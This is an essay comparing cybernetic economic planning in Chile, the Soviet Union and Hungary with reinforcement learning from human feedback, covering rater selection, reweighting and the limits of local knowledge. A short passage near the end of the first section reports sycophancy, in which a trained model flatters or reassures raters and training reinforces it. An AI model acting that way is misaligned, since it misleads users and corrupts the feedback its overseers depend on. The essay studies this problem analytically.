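# Lessons from cybernetic government for steering AI with human feedback

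## Cybernetic government and human feedback: the background

A government that manages an economy and a company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model face a similar problem. Each has to steer something too complex for anyone at the centre to observe directly, and each depends on signals from many people, such as factory managers who report their output or paid workers who judge a chatbot's answers. In the second half of the twentieth century, several governments tried to solve the problem with computers, telecommunications and the young science of cybernetics. Chile and the Soviet Union made the best-known attempts, with smaller ones in West Germany, Hungary, China and Uruguay. AI developers have since built their own systems for turning human judgments into corrections, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

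### Cybernetics and the feedback loop

Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in machines, organisms and organisations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of its founders, described it in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Eden Medina counts this definition among the most cited.

The central idea of cybernetics is the feedback loop, which measures a system's results and uses them to correct what the system does next. In a heated laboratory water bath, for example, a thermometer reads the temperature, a controller compares the reading with a target, and the heater switches on or off. The controller needs no information about why the water cooled, since the correction is the same whether someone opened a window or put in a cold flask. The correction comes a little late, because the water has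 to cool before the thermometer can register a change.

Wiener and his colleagues thought that a thermostat, a nervous system and a society all pursue goals in the same way, by acting on their surroundings and receiving information about the results, as the historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). Soviet critics in the early 1950s called cybernetics "a modish pseudo-science". By 1961 the Communist Party had written cybernetics into its programme, and Soviet economists were describing economic planning as a giant feedback system, which they hoped to perfect by managing its flow of information.

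Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, was less hopeful. He wrote of the society around him, "There is no homeostasis whatever", meaning that it lacked the steady state a good regulator maintains. He saw boom and bust, dictatorship and revolution. He thought control over the means of communication was the most destabilising force, and Gerovitch notes that he had both Stalin's Russia and McCarthy's America in mind. So Wiener already doubted that a society would regulate itself well just because messages circulated within it.

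### Variety and Ashby's law

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a mathematical account of the most a regulator can achieve. It uses variety, the number of distinct states a system can be in, as a measure of the system's complexity.

Ashby set the problem up as a game. The world makes a move, which he calls a disturbance. The regulator sees the move and chooses a response. A table then fixes the outcome for every pair of disturbance and response, and the regulator tries to keep the outcomes within a small acceptable set. Here is such a table, with eight disturbances and two responses:

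| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

A regulator that always plays A allows all eight outcomes. One that plays A against the odd-numbered disturbances and B against the even-numbered ones gets only a, c, e and g. Four is the minimum because no outcome appears twice in the same column, so each outcome can result from at most two of the eight disturbances, one met with A and one with B. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain.

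It is convenient to count variety in bits, that is, as a logarithm to base 2. Eight disturbances are 3 bits, two responses are 1 bit, and four outcomes are 2 bits. Division becomes subtraction: 3 − 1 = 2. Writing V for variety in bits, Ashby's law of requisite variety is then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

If the disturbances don't change, the only way to lower this floor is to give the regulator more responses. The Cybernetics Society records Ashby's slogan as "only variety can destroy variety".

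The law also limits what a regulator can do with poor information. A response helps only if it matches the disturbance, so Ashby concluded that nobody can regulate more than they can communicate. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in total. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation. His orders go out at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits, so he could not make full use of complete intelligence even if he had it. Ashby also applied the argument to politics. People commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, he observed, but as a regulator Hitler had only the power of one man. He added that the future would have to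 test this claim.

The simple form of the law assumes that under a fixed response every disturbance leads to a different result. This assumption matters in practice because many disturbances often have the same result. A warm coat, for example, helps against wind, snow and a broken boiler. Ashby covered such cases by supposing that each outcome appears *k* times in a column, which lowers the floor by a further log *k*. If every outcome in the eight-row example appeared twice per column, two responses could reduce the outcomes to two (3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit). Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions and moves more or less at random, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The example counts against the slogan, but it counts less against the extended law, since Ashby allowed that the surroundings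 themselves may absorb part of the variety.

A centre short of variety therefore has two options besides hiring more signallers. It can leave most of the regulating to people on the spot, who see more and can do more about it. The designers in Chile relied on this approach, at least in theory. The centre can also look for regularities so that it can apply what it learns from a few cases to many, which is the approach RLHF relies on.

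Neither the law nor the loop determines what the target should be. Ashby put a separate controller in his diagram to choose the target, and showed that the better the regulator works, the more completely that controller controls the outcome. With a perfect regulator, whoever sets the target would have complete control, whatever the target is.

### Beer's model and three projects

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, read Wiener's book in the early 1950s and redefined cybernetics as the "science of effective organization". He designed his main theoretical work, the Viable System Model, to balance central control against local freedom, and patterned it on the human nervous system. Beer held that any organisation able to survive on its own needs five functions. Operating units do the work. Coordination stops them from getting in each other's way. Internal management allots resources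 and oversees the whole from day to day. An outward-looking function studies the environment and the future. Policy, at the top, decides what the organisation is for and settles conflicts between present and future needs. The same five functions repeat at every level, from the workshop to the plant that contains it, the industry and the state. Each level is supposed to absorb the disturbances it can deal with and leave only the remainder for the level above. Beer meant this arrangement to satisfy Ashby's law without an enormous head office. He explained the model to Salvador Allende, Chile's president, in November 1971. When he reached the top position, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people". Beer told Medina this story some thirty years later, and the interpreter confirmed his account of the meeting (Medina, 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

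Beer was in Santiago to work on what became Project Cybersyn (1971–73). Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, had asked him to help manage the industries that Allende's socialist government was rapidly nationalising. Their team planned a network of telex machines (teleprinters that exchange typed messages over existing lines), software named Cyberstride to detect significant changes in daily factory figures, an economic simulator, and an operations room where officials would view the results. By January 1973 they had working prototypes of everything except the simulator. The military stopped the work after the coup of 11 September 1973.

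In the same period, Beer planned Cyberfolk, also called the People Project, which would let citizens continuously register their satisfaction on dials and would display the total centrally. The project produced only a handful of prototype meters, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022) review the technical record.

OGAS, the "All-State Automated System", was a much larger scheme. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed it in 1962 as a computer network for managing the whole Soviet economy, with one centre in Moscow, several hundred regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones in factories and enterprises. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, describes a system in which state plans would still take the place of market prices, and computer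 models would make the planning faster. On 1 October 1970 the Politburo left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved", a phrase quoted in a review of Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation*. By the 1980s there was only a patchwork of local factory systems that could not communicate with each other.

Glushkov's case for OGAS was in effect an argument from variety. In the mid-1970s he told an interviewer that running the Soviet economy properly took about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a year. A person without a machine can do perhaps a million a year, so the work would need ten billion clerks, more than twice the world's population at the time. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* reproduces this estimate, along with an earlier one that paper-based planning would need a bureaucracy almost forty times larger by 1980. These are rough numbers from a man seeking funds, and they concern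 only the capacity to calculate, while a faster computer would not improve the reports that factories feed into it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This gives the model a wide range of abilities but doesn't specifically train it to be useful. Its developers then want qualities such as helpfulness and tact, which are hard to write down as a formula but which people can usually recognise. RLHF uses this human judgment in three steps.

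1. People compare outputs. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater (a person, paid or a user, whose judgment the developer records) marks which is better.
2. A second model learns to predict those choices. Developers call it the reward model. Once trained, it can give any answer a score, including answers that no person has ever read.
3. The developers train the original model towards high scores. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Usually there is also a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

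In the terms used earlier, the raters are the thermometer, and the reward model is an attempt to work from very few readings. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a hundred thousand choices carry less than Ashby's signallers could send in a day, while the requests users may type are practically unlimited. The method can work only because what makes one answer clear or rude tends to make thousands of others clear or rude too, and the reward model can learn this pattern. Where the pattern breaks, the score is a guess. The score is always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters, and the training in step 3 optimizes that proxy.

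Raters are no longer the only source of correction. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write down principles and an AI model uses them to criticise and revise answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers as a rater would. This gives far more feedback for the money, but the second model's errors affect that feedback. For some tasks developers can do without a judge. They compare a mathematics answer with a known solution, or run code against tests, and reward the model for passing. As of 2026, developers commonly combine all of these methods with human comparisons in training.

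The mixture mainly changes where people enter the loop. People still write the principles, decide which tests count as success, and check whether the AI judge agrees with human judges. A test of code is also a proxy, since a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a case nobody thought to include. For much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice on a quarrel with a sister, no test exists, so training has to rely on somebody's preference.

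### Where the comparison fails

An economy differs from a trained model in how it can be controlled and in the role people play. Chile's factories existed before Cybersyn, and the people in them had their own interests, could refuse instructions and could go on strike. A developer can change a model's internal parameters directly, restore an earlier version when a new one fails, or ask it the same question a thousand times, but Allende's government could not rerun 1972 with a different policy. The Chilean managers who supplied the figures were also among the people the government was trying to steer, whereas a rater is outside the model and normally has no stake in how an answer scores. Lessons about collecting and combining signals may therefore carry over to AI better than lessons about obedience.

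The Chilean evidence is also thinner than the project's fame suggests, because Cybersyn never ran as designed. According to Shalizi, the telex network worked and the Cyberstride software ran, but figures took so long to reach the only available mainframe and come back that the software failed to catch trouble early, as it was meant to. He found no sign that any decision-maker consulted the simulator. The screens in the operations room were not connected to a computer and showed slides with hand-drawn charts. He concludes that a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard, useful if it measured the right things and its users had the power to act on them, but no substitute for a market.

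The government did get a quick way to send messages. When truck owners went on strike across the country in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where fuel was needed. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. People who used the network told Medina that it helped the government survive the strike. Shalizi agrees that it gave the government more time, but points out that the coordination didn't use Cyberstride or any cybernetic principle, and that the strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the network could help during the strike even though the cybernetic theory remained untested.

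The coup makes the record even harder to interpret. The United States had cut off credit, and the opposition was trying to bring the economy to a halt. Medina writes that by late 1972 Flores himself had concluded that Cybersyn could not address runaway inflation or the threat of violence. Because soldiers shut the project down after less than two years, its record can show which difficulties its builders ran into but not whether the finished system would have steered anything. This limitation is even greater for OGAS, which its planners expected to take thirty years.

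The remaining difference, which makes the AI case harder than the historical ones, is that a model's output can affect the judgment of the person rating it. Steel does not influence the person who weighs it, but a model's answer is language addressed to its rater, and it can flatter, reassure or sound more certain than it should. If raters reward such answers even slightly more often, training will make them more common, even if no one asked for them and the model has no intention to deceive. Researchers call one result sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. Governments have had something like this problem, since a minister who controls the newspapers also shapes the opinion that is meant to correct him, as Wiener warned. But in Wiener's case the people doing the steering distort the signal, whereas in RLHF the distortion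 can come from the model they are trying to steer, and their own training method will strengthen it.

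## Who supplied the signals

Cybersyn drew its figures from nationalised factories, but engineers from Santiago largely decided which figures the factories would send. Similarly, raters supply the judgments used to train AI, while the developer usually chooses the raters and the answers they compare. In both cases, the people who send the signals may be few and may differ from the people the system affects.

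### From the factory to the mainframe

To bring a factory into Cybersyn, engineers from the state development corporation and the Chilean Technological Institute visited it, met managers and workers, drew a flow chart of production, and chose what to measure. They wanted to know the stocks of raw material and finished goods, the state of any process that might hold up the rest, and attendance. Medina (2014) reports about five variables per plant in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, the Spanish translation of her article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). Beer recalled ten or a dozen indices. They may have been counting different things, since Beer's method computed several indices from one measurement.

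The engineers coded the flow chart onto punched cards for the mainframe in Santiago. After that, the factory only had to report its figures. If a textile mill had 450 of its 500 employees at work one day, someone at the firm typed the attendance figure into a telex message with the day's other numbers. Staff at the state computing company then entered the numbers on the mainframe, which ran the statistical checks. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that the figures came in every afternoon. In his early reports, Beer promised control of the economy in real time, but each firm reported once a day.

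Beer would have preferred a small computer in every factory, but Chile could not afford that. The state computing company had four large machines and could spare time on only one. All the factories' data therefore went to the capital, even though the scheme was meant to strengthen their control over their own affairs. Beer planned one safeguard, which was to let each factory add any index it liked without telling anyone what the numbers meant. The software would monitor that index too.

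Collecting the daily figures was harder than choosing them. Benadof recalled that staff had to keep reminding managers to send their data, which frustrated the whole team. The project sometimes won managers over by offering them a free telex machine, and owners of private factories asked to join to get one. Once the machine was installed, managers had less to gain from sending data. Shalizi points out that they were extremely busy and that the late warnings were of little help to them. The gaps in the data were probably not random. A manager who has run out of cotton has less time for the telex than one whose mill is running smoothly, so the factories that sent nothing may have included many of those in the worst trouble.

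The team planned to have thirty firms connected by August 1972. By May 1973 the system included 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, at least to some extent. Medina takes this figure from Allende's message to Congress that month. Beer gave much higher figures, putting coverage at about 60 per cent of enterprises in October 1972 and elsewhere at some 400 enterprises. If a hundred-odd firms made up 26.7 per cent, the nationalised sector had roughly 400, so Beer was perhaps counting every firm the telex network could reach. He conceded that the team had not yet calibrated the software for many of the data series. Allende's figure is safer, since a president defending his record had no reason to understate it.

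The connected firms earned half of the sector's income, and on average each earned nearly three times as much as an unconnected firm. Starting with large firms was sensible, but an official who relied on their figures to understand nationalised industry would have known little about the small ones.

### Absenteeism as a measure of unease

Most of the indices concerned materials and machines, but Beer also wanted a measure of what he called "social unease". The best he could think of was absenteeism, which he calculated by dividing the number of people on the payroll by the number present. The mill would score about 1.11 with 450 of its 500 workers present, and 1.25 with only 400. Beer had learnt from the work of R. W. Revans, a professor who had studied the matter since the 1950s, that absence is some indication of morale. The measure was also easy to collect, and workers didn't have to tell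 a government engineer what they thought of their managers.

But people miss work for many reasons besides unease, such as influenza, a bus that doesn't come, or a morning spent queueing for food, which was a real possibility in Chile as shortages spread. Unease can also leave attendance unchanged when workers cannot afford to lose a day's pay. It can even raise attendance, as when workers occupy a factory to get rid of its manager. Medina notes that Chilean workers did take over factories in these years, sometimes against Allende's wishes.

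A jump in absenteeism was therefore a good reason to call the plant and ask what had happened, but a poor basis for deciding what to do about it. If the government had tried to improve the number itself, it could have fined absentees. Attendance would have risen, but the figure would have become a worse guide to morale.

### How far workers took part

When Beer first presented the plan, Allende insisted that it be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic, and that workers take part. Beer believed that the project met these conditions. By his account, workers' committees ran most of the roughly 300 newly nationalised firms, often under an interventor, a government-appointed manager. Older state firms, such as those in steel and energy, kept their conventional managements. The engineers had instructions to explain the flow chart to the people in the plant, get their help in drawing it, and agree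 the measures with them. The project also ran intensive workshops in two large companies. Beer wrote that the workers there quickly grasped the problems of production and organisation, and found the operations room exciting, if somewhat overwhelming.

Medina's evidence is less favourable. Engineers often condescended to workers, or ignored them and dealt only with managers. They also tended to play down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. Most workers never learned that the system existed, so Beer's offer of a private index for each factory had little practical effect. Much of this evidence comes from an engineer who modelled textile factories. In April 1973 he wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager really motivated by the central idea.

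Shalizi is blunter, writing that ordinary workers "were uninvolved" and dismissing Beer's claims about their role in choosing the variables as "just talk". His judgment rests mainly on Medina's later book, so it isn't independent evidence. Beer's own admissions are stronger evidence because they count against him. He conceded that Chilean professionals were inclined to look down on workers, that there had been several incidents, and that the engineers did not always consult people in the intended spirit. He also expected that spreading the workshops from company to company would take ten years. He planned ten-day courses built around films to speed this up, but the coup ended the training programmes before they could show results.

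There is one clear case of workers using the data. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, the interventor told Medina that employees cited the charted production figures when they asked for bonuses, and used them to promote collective output over individual results. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he also directed the state computing company, and Mademsa dropped the project when he left. The eleven people Medina interviewed for the article were officials, engineers and advisers, so there is little direct evidence of what factory workers thought of Cybersyn. It seems that worker participation was a genuine part of the plan and that a few firms practised it, but that elsewhere engineers and managers usually decided what a plant would report.

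The people in charge also disagreed about what participation should mean. Herman Schwember, who ran the workshops, later wrote that workers needed effective channels for feedback but should also learn to accept expert advice, and even to demand it. Beer came to think that workers should build the models themselves, and wrote to Allende to say so. In Schwember's view, workers could take part by supplying and using the numbers, but Beer wanted them to decide what to count.

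### Who rates AI models

Most people who give feedback to AI are in the position Schwember described. They judge the answers they are shown, while someone else decides what to ask and how to use their judgments. Feedback comes from hired raters, ordinary users, survey panels and, increasingly, other models.

Hired raters supplied much of the early feedback. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 labellers, most of them English-speaking. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use their models or be affected by them.

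Users are far more numerous, but few of them rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for software developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6 per cent of turns, in 2 per cent of conversations. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs when an answer was unhelpful. When the problem seemed serious or harmful, some first looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs only registered a vote. A developer who relies on the thumbs may therefore miss some of the most important complaints.

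The French government has built a public channel for this sort of feedback. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where anyone can ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It opened in October 2024 and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors need no account, so taking part is easy, but the organisers have little idea of who is voting. Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education account for nearly a third of the prompts, so students are probably over-represented, though nobody can say by how much. Before publishing the data, the organisers remove every conversation in which they detect personal information, about 5 per cent of the total. This protects users, but it probably removes many of the questions people ask about their own illnesses, families and jobs.

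### PRISM and the choice of raters

With a survey panel, researchers can know who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and how an AI model should behave, then held up to six conversations with models: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a matter that divided their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study took place in late 2023, so the models are long out of date, but the findings about sampling do not depend on them.

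The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among participants in Africa. The researchers then ran a simulation to find out who loses when a small group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew a random group of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let it pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people.

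Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants did better than representative groups on the population average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this harm. No model could have pleased everyone. Even when the most popular model was on offer, it was American participants' first choice only 45 per cent of the time.

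PRISM's participants were all English-speaking adults who did paid tasks online, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. More recent work has used larger panels but has not removed these limits. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and adjusted the results to match census data. Age divided the participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

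All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Their finding is still plausible, since PRISM's independent team also found large differences between groups, but both studies drew their participants from Prolific. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which also used Prolific, found that education levels differed between language groups and that there were too few Chinese participants to balance the samples. It also notes that many Prolific workers are experienced at evaluating AI and have an incentive to pay attention, so they may not behave like ordinary users.

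### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the underrepresented groups. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 ratings of some behaviour, 900 from group X and 100 from group Y. In group X 80 per cent approve, and in group Y 30 per cent, so the unweighted approval rate is (720 + 30) / 1,000, or 75 per cent. If the two groups are equally large in the population, they should count equally, which gives 55 per cent.

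To correct the result, the developer weights each rating by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. A rating from X then counts for 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a rating from Y for 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each person in Y has nine times the weight of a person in X. This makes the result less precise, because half of it depends on 100 people. If every rating came from a different person picked at random within each group, a balanced sample of about 325 people would be as precise as these 1,000.

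The correction also assumes that the 100 raters from Y resemble the rest of Y. People who sign up to test chatbots may like them more than their neighbours do. If only 10 per cent of Y at large approve, true approval is 45 per cent, but the weighted figure is still 55 per cent. Census weights can correct for age or ethnicity, but not for whatever leads a person to join a panel. If nobody from Y took part, there are no votes to weight. On the French website, the developer would not know which votes to adjust.

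Reweighting also can't make up for a question that nobody asked. In Chile, an official could have adjusted the figures to account for the missing small firms, but not to recover a variable that the engineers had left off the flow chart. AI developers face the same limit when raters never see the answer they would have preferred.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that addresses their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, raters can choose the kindest, but their choices won't show whether any of them wanted a religious one.

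To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to favour tradition or secular reasoning, and security or individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same questions to 21 models in English, and nearly all the answers leaned secular and individualist. The range of the models' answers covered only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. Raters usually see at most four answers from one model, and on average only 15 per cent of such sets of four contained a traditional answer.

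Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could learn the missing values from PRISM, the most diverse open dataset then available. They kept its questions and original answers but had GPT-4o stand in for a rater with a given value and pick the answer that better expressed it. Models trained on these choices beat their untrained versions hardly more often than chance. The researchers then had a single model write four answers "that represent diverse values" to each question. With most training methods, models trained on these new answers beat their untrained versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. PRISM had recruited its participants carefully, but its original answers were too similar for models to learn the missing values from them.

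The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same AI judge chose the training examples and scored the results. The judge also made errors. In a check against 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 86 per cent of the time on tradition versus secular reasoning and 78 per cent on security versus autonomy. But the same judge scored both sets of answers, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

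The team used this method to build a new dataset, Community Alignment. Here it is beside PRISM and HH, an early dataset from Anthropic:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
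| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 questions in Community Alignment, so researchers can see where raters disagree about the same answers. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in their own words, which let them object to something the options left out. Raters wrote many of the questions themselves, but a model wrote the answers they chose from, and the raters came from only five countries.

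Better samples and more varied answers help only if the raters have a preference to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often have none, and that a rater may pick one of two answers only because the task requires a choice. If so, the developer would have to find out which judgments reflect real preferences before deciding how much weight to give each group of raters.

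## What people can and cannot report

A rater may firmly prefer an answer without being able to tell whether it is correct. A factory manager may know how to get through the week on half the usual cotton but have no place to record this on the daily report form. Economists argued over the manager's problem long before chatbots existed, because it affects whether a central office could know enough to run an economy.

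### Hayek on local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody ever has all the information needed to plan an economy, because it exists only in scattered pieces, incomplete and often contradictory, in the heads of separate people. He conceded to the planners that if one mind knew what everybody wanted, what resources existed and what people could make from them, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic.

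The economist Hayek accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, and someone in a workshop knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays. Such facts are worth money for only a few days.

Much of this knowledge is also lost when a clerk turns it into statistics, because a total combines things that differ in place and quality. A total of two hundred tonnes of cotton may include eighty tonnes of a grade that the nearest mill can't spin. Hayek added that totals look steadier than the economy they describe because people keep making small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

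Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied this information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened. He compared the price system to a telecommunications system that lets each producer watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

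Prices have limits too. Hayek admitted that they work less well when they are rigid, and that the adjustments are never perfect. They also reflect only wants that people can pay for, so a hungry family with no income has no effect on the price of bread. Hayek's argument is more convincing about where knowledge is than about whether markets respond to everything people know or need.

### Lange's computer

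In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could imitate a market. The board would announce prices, raise them where demand exceeded supply, lower them where supply exceeded demand, and keep adjusting them until the two matched. Lange was answering Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who by his account had said that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that rational planning required.

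In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer could now be shorter: "so what's the trouble?" A computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old, slow computing device that overshoots and may never settle. Every price change along the way makes some people richer and others poorer, while a computer can go through the same trials without affecting anyone.

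Lange thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer. He also noted that socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, which would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He considered computers best suited to planning long-term investment. A large investment changes the conditions that current prices reflect, so planners would need to calculate future prices that were not yet available from any market.

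Faster computing answers the objection that there are too many equations to solve, which Lange attributed to Hayek and Robbins. It doesn't answer Hayek's 1945 essay, which had already granted that the solution follows once somebody has the data. Better communications help a little more, since a message about an idle machine can now reach the capital in time to be useful, but somebody still has to think of sending it. People often discover what they know only when a problem comes up. A mill manager who has never listed "could manage with coarser yarn" among the mill's capacities will say so at once if the fine yarn fails to arrive.

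### Two-level planning

A centre might get round part of this difficulty by leaving the details with each branch of industry and asking only how much the branch would gain from a little more of some resource. In Hungary, the economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták worked out such a procedure in *Two-Level Planning* (1965), which splits one very large planning problem among "sectors" that can each solve their own part. The centre allots resources to the sectors. Each sector works out its best plan with what it has received and reports the value of one more unit of each resource, which economists call a shadow price. The centre then moves resources towards the sectors that reported higher values and asks again.

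Suppose the centre has 100 units of steel. Sector A can turn x units into output worth 20√x, and sector B can turn y units into output worth 10√y. The centre knows neither formula. One more unit is worth about 10/√x to A and 5/√y to B, and the sectors report back only these two numbers.

| Round | Steel to A | Steel to B | One more unit in A | One more unit in B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
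| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 212.1 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 222.1 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 221.4 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 223.6 |

In the first round, steel is worth twice as much to A as to B, so the centre moves some from B to A. By the third round it has moved too much, and B now reports the higher value. When A has 80 and B has 20, steel is worth the same to both, and no transfer can raise the total. Algebra gives the same result, since 10/√x equals 5/√y when x is four times y.

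The centre has to keep asking because each answer holds only near the allocation that produced it. If it treated the first report as fixed and gave all the steel to A, the total would fall to 200, below where it started. Kornai and Lipták faced a harder version of this problem because their sectors used linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of limits. In linear programming, the value of another unit stays constant over a range and then jumps, so a centre that always favoured the highest report would swing between extreme allocations. They therefore treated planning as a game between the centre and the sectors, in which both sides blend each new move with their earlier ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, the value of this game equals the best result a fully informed centre could achieve.

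Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, called the arrangement a control system with "negative feedback", since the reports from below continually correct the instructions from above. The rounds take place on paper, before anybody produces anything. He warned against mistaking them for a real market, because no unsold stock carries over from one round to the next, while in a market one month's unsold shoes are still in the warehouse the following month.

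The procedure partly answers Hayek's objection, because the centre never collects the local details. But a "sector" was a branch of industry with its own mathematical model, and somebody first had to write down what its factories could do. The idle machine could affect the shadow price only if the model already included it.

### What happened in Hungary

Kornai led the first attempt to use such a model for the whole economy, to prepare for the 1966–70 plan. The model had 2,424 variables and covered 491 products, from anthracite to canned meat, in 46 sectors under seven ministries. At the height of the work, he had up to ten full-time economists and another 150 to 200 people who occasionally supplied data or advice. All of them were volunteers. He thought they kept to common definitions more strictly than the official planning system did, although nobody on the project could enforce them.

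The two-level method converged too slowly on the computers available in Hungary, and the total swung up and down instead of improving steadily. The best-known alternative, by the Americans George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe, was also too slow. The team fell back on a cruder procedure that started from an existing plan and improved it step by step, with planners re-examining the results between computer runs. Some of the calculations for single industries were ready in time, but the team didn't finish those for the whole economy until 1968, two years into the plan they were supposed to inform.

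According to the model's late results, a plan devoted to consumption could have raised consumption 5.2 per cent above the official target for the final year. A plan devoted to earning dollars would have changed the output of 172 products by more than a fifth, or started or stopped their production. Nobody tried either plan, so these figures don't show what Hungary could have achieved.

A smaller model had more influence. It divided production into only 23 sectors, and the National Planning Office consulted it in 1969 while drafting the plan for 1971–75. The first results came in February, two months after the draft they concerned, and indicated that the draft was not feasible. The planners then asked what would have to change, how far foreign trade could vary, and how they might divide resources between consumption and investment. By June the results were arriving together with the planners'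 own documents. Kornai counted this as the first time in Hungary that the calculations had kept up with the planning. They kept up because the model used coarser categories, which left out more of the local detail.

Looking back on the project, Kornai criticised the ideas of issuing all instructions by computer and steering firms by calculated prices, which he together called "Computopia". Shadow prices had changed abruptly when somebody added a constraint or chose a different objective, and he asked which of the dozens of resulting price lists a firm should obey. He also thought that real ministries would manage two to four exchanges of information per plan, while the theory might need hundreds. Separately, he expected managers to distort their reports. He recommended leaving daily production to the market and using the models for investment, much as Lange had.

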